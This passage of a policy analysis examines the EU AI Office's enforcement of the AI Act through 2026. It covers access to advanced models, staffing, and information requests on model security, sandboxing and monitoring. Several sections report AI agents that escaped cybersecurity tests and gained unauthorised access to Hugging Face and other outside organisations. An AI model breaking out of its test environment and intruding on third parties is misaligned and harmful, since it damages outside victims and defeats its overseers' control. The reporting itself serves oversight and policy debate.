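| AI Office | OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber | May 2026 | Schaefer reported on 12 May that OpenAI was sharing it |
| AI Office | Mythos | None reported | None reported |
| ENISA | Mythos | 30 or 31 May 2026 | Testing of Mythos 5 confirmed on 10 September |
| ENISA | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Within about a week of release on 3 September |

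### What Parliament asked, and what Virkkunen answered

In May, 30 MEPs from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen that EU cybersecurity rules were not prepared for the new hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access (The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*).

Parliament's internal market committee held a debate on 6 May, which Anthropic declined to attend because of the short notice. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, the Danish MEP Christel Schaldemose asked whether the EU had the money and skills to build models for its own protection. Leila Chaibi, from France, doubted that the rules could handle open-source models with similar abilities, which she thought could exist within six to twelve months. In reply, Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, pointed to the powers the Commission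 would gain on 2 August.

Most of these questions, and much of the plenary debate on 19 May, were about cyberdefence and dependence on American companies. Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked more directly about the Office. He wanted to know how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on them.

Virkkunen replied with the June 2026 staff figures and said that ENISA also supported the Commission. According to Agence Europe, she added that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" once the powers began.

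This answers Müller's first question reasonably well but the second poorly. The AI Safety unit was strong in cybersecurity, which was the expertise needed for Mythos, but the answer did not include how many people could test a model that outperforms most experts.

In an April article that LaCasse cites, Politico reported that some of the Office's own officials considered it understaffed and without the authority to respond to a major crisis.

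The Commission also seems to have seen a gap. On 7 July it announced a call to set up an EU capacity for evaluating models, which would support the Office's regulatory work and should be running in 2027. It also planned a blueprint for access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them. These measures would have been useful in April. Anthropic did appear before the committee on 14 July, when MEPs questioned it about the security of its products (IAPP).

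### Staff, powers or the company's choice?

Officials mostly pointed to powers the Office did not yet have. Before August, it could only ask for access to models. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said in May that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it.

Even if the Office had received its powers earlier, they might not have settled the matter. The Act's duties apply to models on the EU market, and Anthropic had given Mythos to a small group of mainly American organisations. Sioli spoke of what she hoped Anthropic would have done "if and when" it released the model to the public. Anthropic could have argued that a model it was not selling in Europe was outside the Office's authority, and the dispute would have taken time to resolve.

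Anthropic's own choice explains more of the lack of access than the law or the weak regulator does, since OpenAI was subject to both and offered access anyway. Anthropic was not entirely free to do the same because, according to Schaefer, the US government opposed wider access to Mythos. For about three weeks in June and early July, the US government controlled that decision.

Staffing mattered less directly. The British institute cannot compel a company either, and it was testing Mythos by early June. Harry Law, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, suggested to Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted only the best outside testers and minimal risk of leaks. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" next to the institute's "proven track record". Law was guessing at the company's motives, and Britain's close security ties with the United States may have helped just as much. Still,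 a company that can choose its testers will prefer people who find real problems and keep the model secure, and the institute had far more technical staff than the Office.

Europe was also partly responsible for the delay after the offer. The confirmation came in September, 102 days after the last day of May. The American controls account directly for at most 25 of those days, and the EU had to spend some of the rest arranging secure access. But ENISA got GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, so a slow agency can't be the whole explanation.

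On balance, Anthropic and the US government decided whether the EU would get access to Mythos, and the Office had nothing to bargain with. More evaluators would not have been enough to get the Office access in April, but they would have made it a more attractive partner and better able to use the model once it had access.

### Time to learn, or a year lost?

The case for the year without powers is that a young team needed it. Christoph thinks the collaborative phase "served its purpose". If the Office had received all its powers in August 2025, it would have had to run its first evaluations with both senior technical posts empty, no contractors and no procedural rules. A large company could have challenged a badly prepared case in court and won, which would have weakened later cases too. Instead, staff could read the first Model Reports, talk to the people who wrote them and learn what a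 good one looks like. The Office also kept growing during the year.

The case against is that models kept advancing in the meantime. Sioli told MEPs in May that Mythos's hacking skills came with large gains in its other abilities, and that other models would soon follow. During that time the Office mostly knew only what companies chose to tell it, which is a weak basis for supervision. It found this out after the security incidents of summer 2026, when it judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered to be insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews).

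The first argument is convincing for evaluations and fines, which are difficult and easy to get wrong, but much less so for information requests. The Office had the lawyer and the one or two specialists needed to write to the major providers in autumn 2025 and ask where their training-data summaries were. Instead of making all the powers start on the same day, the legislators could have let the Office demand documents from August 2025 and delayed evaluations and fines until the following year. A company could have refused without being fined, but its refusal would have been on record when fines became possible.

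## What has the Office done with its enforcement powers since August 2026?

In its first four months of enforcement, the AI Office demanded information from more than 30 AI companies. It then put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines. The Next Web's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies and could open them in December or January.

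| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | Enforcement powers begin |
| 3 August | The Commission announces three reporting channels |
| 24 August | The Office sends its first information requests |
| 26 August | Virkkunen and a Commission spokesman confirm them |
| By 9 October | The Commission demands more information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal investigations are in preparation |

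### Channels for complaints and whistleblowers

According to the European Commission, anyone can use the Office's complaint tool to report a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises. People who work with a provider of AI systems or GPAI models can report possible violations securely through the whistleblower tool. Companies that build products on another provider's model can use a separate channel if they suspect that provider of breaking the rules.

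A member of the public with a complaint about a model fits none of these descriptions well. For example, a novelist might think a company ignored an opt-out when it trained its model. The novelist doesn't work with the company or build on the model, and the complaint tool is for AI systems. If the company also runs a chatbot on the model, the novelist could still try the complaint tool.

Tips from insiders are especially valuable to a regulator with few evaluators, because an employee may know of a problem that outside testers would take months to find. The Commission does not appear to have published how many tips it has received.

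### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. That fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, in which Virkkunen said the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that a spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives the later date of 1 September, when the Commission made a further statement about the same requests.

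Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, while only some developers of the most advanced models had to answer questions on safety and security. Mätzler likewise writes that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Reports that more than 30 companies received safety questions have probably merged the two groups.

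The safety questions cover three subjects, according to Virkkunen's interview with Euractiv and her remarks in October, which Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, summarises:

- **Security:** how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of
- **External evaluation:** how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with safety recommendations from outside
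- **Monitoring:** how developers keep track of what people do with a model after its release

These are good subjects for a first round of questions. A company that gives outside evaluators little access can hardly hide it in a truthful answer, so the Office learns something before it tests anything. The security answers are harder to judge, because almost any developer can describe its test environment as secure, and it takes an engineer to ask what would happen if one part of it failed.

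The Office sent the copyright questions to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. It had known about the problem since at least March, when *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported an official's complaint that larger providers hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The Office sent the formal requests five months later, as soon as it could.

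Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, the Commission can fine a company for a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. Euractiv describes a similar procedure for these requests. If a company doesn't reply, the Commission sends a new request, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that one. A company can therefore delay for some time with little risk.

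The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it had been in close dialogue with some of them. It is therefore unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission questioned in October, were among those it wrote to in August.

### How AI agents under test broke into outside organisations

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had escaped from a test of their hacking abilities and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

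*EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the three cases. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, and it halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The article also reports OpenAI's disclosure on 1 October that it had warned over 100 organisations about possible intrusions by its agents.

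The timing was awkward for the Commission, which could not yet compel either company to answer. Soares reported on 30 July that the small-business group DIGITAL SME had complained that Europe responded to the first autonomous intrusion on record with "silence". The next day, senior Commission officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). This was a weak response to a break-in, but the Commission's enforcement powers did not begin for another two days.

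### The October questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Office found the two companies' voluntary documents insufficient and then sent formal requests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described these requests as the Act's first enforcement test.

The first of these requests is better dated to 9 October than to 14 October, the date Faisal gives. Faisal's date is the day Virkkunen spoke about enforcement at a summit in Dublin. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported it on 12 October. Some of the questions may have gone out a few days later, since the Scientific Panel suggested questions after its special meeting on 9 October.

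According to a Commission spokesperson whom Uuk cites, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The European Commission says the Panel had discussed the same subject at its special meeting. Uuk's summary dates from late November but matches Bloomberg's description of the October requests, so it probably describes the same requests.

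The question about effects in the EU matters most for a possible case. Hugging Face is American but has European users, and some of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified may be European. If the answers identify victims in the EU, the Commission will find it easier to justify acting on a test that an American company ran.

Both companies have replied. On 4 December, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers. That means it had not begun an evaluation or formal proceedings against either company by then.

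### Does the Act cover a test before release?

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market. The exemption lets developers experiment without complying with the whole law at every step. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told Euronews that the Act therefore did not apply to them.

According to Faisal, Commission officials argue that the exemption no longer covers a test once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for instance to Hugging Face's users in the EU. Bloomberg's sources described another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

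The argument from effects makes sense as policy, because a law about large-scale harm would have a strange gap if it ignored a model's attack on outside companies just because the attack happened before the model's release. But the exemption depends on when the activity takes place, and its wording contains no exception for activities that cause harm. It does contain an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That definition does not describe an agent that got out by accident very well.

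The argument from risk assessment has more support in the Act. A company has to notify the Commission of a systemic-risk model while still developing it, so the Act imposes some duties before release. If a provider's duty to assess risks also starts during development, a badly contained test could breach that duty. The companies' lawyers can answer that notification is one specific duty and does not bring every laboratory experiment under the Act.

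The Commission would have a stronger case over models that were already on sale. Faisal lists the three models in Anthropic's incidents as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, which implies that the company had released the first two in some form. If Anthropic was testing a model that European customers could already use, the exemption would not apply on its ordinary reading. Whether it applies therefore depends on the dates of the tests and releases, and on whether giving a model to selected organisations counts as placing it on the EU market. The answer could differ for each of the three incidents.

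This dispute is about what the law means, so more staff would not settle it. A larger legal team could prepare a better case but could still lose. The Court of Justice has the final say, but it will rule only if a case reaches it. Legislators could rewrite the exemption, but the Digital Omnibus on AI was already taking effect when the companies disclosed the incidents.

Technical staff could help the Office avoid part of the dispute. Suppose an agent escaped because its model ignores instructions to stay within a test environment, and the version on sale does the same. The Office could test that version and require the provider to reduce the risk, without having to prove that the original test fell under the Act. It would need engineers who can reproduce the behaviour without causing another escape.

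### The pace compared with the Digital Services Act

As Christoph argues, the closest precedent is the enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms. The same Commission department enforces the DSA and the AI Act, and it began with large, mostly American companies under both. The platforms' duties under the DSA began in August 2023. Within months the Commission had opened proceedings against X, and it later opened others against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta.

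| Step | DSA, counted from 25 August 2023 | AI Act, counted from 2 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First information request | 48 days | 22 days |
| First formal proceedings | 115 days | None after 126 days |
| First fine | More than two years | None after 126 days |

The AI Office sent its first requests in less than half the time the DSA team took, and to more than 30 companies rather than one. It has since fallen slightly behind. To keep pace, it would have had to open a case by 25 November. If it opens one at the end of January, it will have taken 182 days, about two months longer than the Commission took with X.

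The AI Office had an advantage in this comparison because GPAI providers' duties had applied for a year before its powers began. It could draft its requests in advance, and it already knew which companies had not published a summary of their training data. It was far slower than the DSA team if the count starts in August 2025, when the duties began.

On the other hand, the Office's cases are harder. Anyone with an account can see much of the evidence against a platform, such as misleading design or missing information about advertisements, while an AI company's test records are on its own servers. Christoph also points out that the DSA team had a larger staff and years of experience with EU competition law.

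Little can be inferred from the absence of fines. The Commission imposed none in the first year of the DSA, and its first, €120 million for X, came only in December 2025. Christoph thinks the early DSA proceedings influenced companies even without fines, because platforms that might have treated compliance as a formality saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He does not measure how much the companies changed. If he is right, it matters more that the Office opens cases soon than that it finishes them quickly.

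### Calls to use the powers early

Virkkunen presents the requests as proof that enforcement has begun. According to Bot Mutiny, she said in Dublin that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control" and that the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps. Before the powers took effect, an official had more cautiously described the approach to Soares as a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Office has combined dialogue with enforcement, accepting voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic before demanding more.

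Researchers and civil-society groups had asked for a firmer start in a letter to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen shortly before 2 August. They urged the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the rules would lose credibility without penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet, whose organisation SaferAI was among those behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" and that the signatories wanted their message on record before the first decisions.

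By that standard the Office still has time, since the six months end on 2 February 2027. It also partly followed Touzet's advice to concentrate on the few most capable developers, by sending the safety questions only to companies in that group. It sent the copyright questions to many more companies, but those questions required far less technical work.

The Office could reasonably move more slowly than the letter asks. An early fine would show providers that the Commission is serious about enforcement, but that effect would be undermined if the Court of Justice annulled the fine. A case about the July incidents carries an unusually high risk of annulment. The Office could reduce the risk by starting with a simpler case, such as one against a provider that has still not published its training-data summary.

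According to Uuk, the signatories of the November 2026 open letter on verifying providers' claims also want the Commission to follow up its requests with every power it has, including evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market.

These demands depend on each other. The Office can read a company's answer about its test environment, but if it cannot check the answer, it has to take the company's word. It would then struggle to justify ordering a model's withdrawal or to show that an answer was misleading. Verification should therefore come before the most severe measures. It is also the more expensive demand, because it requires engineers and secure computing as well as legal powers.

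### Staff, skills, the law and political will

The Office took more than two months to send formal questions about the July incidents, even though it had the power to do so from 2 August. Staff shortages are a weak explanation, because such a request needs only a lawyer and one or two specialists, and the Office wrote to more than 30 companies in August. It seems to have preferred voluntary cooperation, as it had for the previous year. That was defensible for a few weeks while the companies were still investigating, but by September this approach let the companies largely decide what the Office could see.

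A lack of technical skills is the most likely reason the Office has not evaluated a model. It could have tested one for systemic risk without waiting for the companies' replies. But testing an agent that can break out of its environment is difficult even for the companies that built it, as the events of July showed. The EU's planned evaluation capacity is not expected to be running until 2027. It would be reckless for the Office to start such a test without a secure place to run it, and having more lawyers would not change that.

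The uncertainty over Article 2(8) best explains why there were no formal proceedings by early December. The Commission has to decide which duty each company may have broken and whether that duty applied at the time. A larger team might have finished reading the replies sooner, but the gap between the Office and the DSA team is only weeks, and the legal question alone could account for it.

The lack of published information about the copyright requests is more puzzling. More than three months after sending them, the Commission has not said which companies replied, which have since released a summary, or whether it sent any second requests. If a thorough review of each reply takes ten working days, thirty replies would take 300 working days, or about four people for those three and a half months. That is a lot for a Regulation and Compliance unit of 34 with other work, and it could explain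 a slow review. It doesn't explain the lack of basic information, since checking whether a company has published a summary takes a few minutes. The Commission may be protecting confidential contacts, or may prefer to give companies a quiet chance to comply.

Political will is the hardest factor to judge from outside. Soares reported that after the Google fine in July, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". An AI case would again concern American companies, and officials almost certainly remember the threat. But the Commission did fine Google, and it has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and publicly confirmed doing so. Fear of retaliation may have affected the Office's work, but it has not prevented the first steps.

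Pressure from Washington may also have eased. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, hoping that a weakened Trump will make one more likely, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A month after the election, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations were near. The Commission may have waited for the vote, but the weeks it needed to read the companies' replies would explain the timing equally well. A delay beyond January would be stronger evidence of political hesitation, especially if the Commission gave no legal reason for it.
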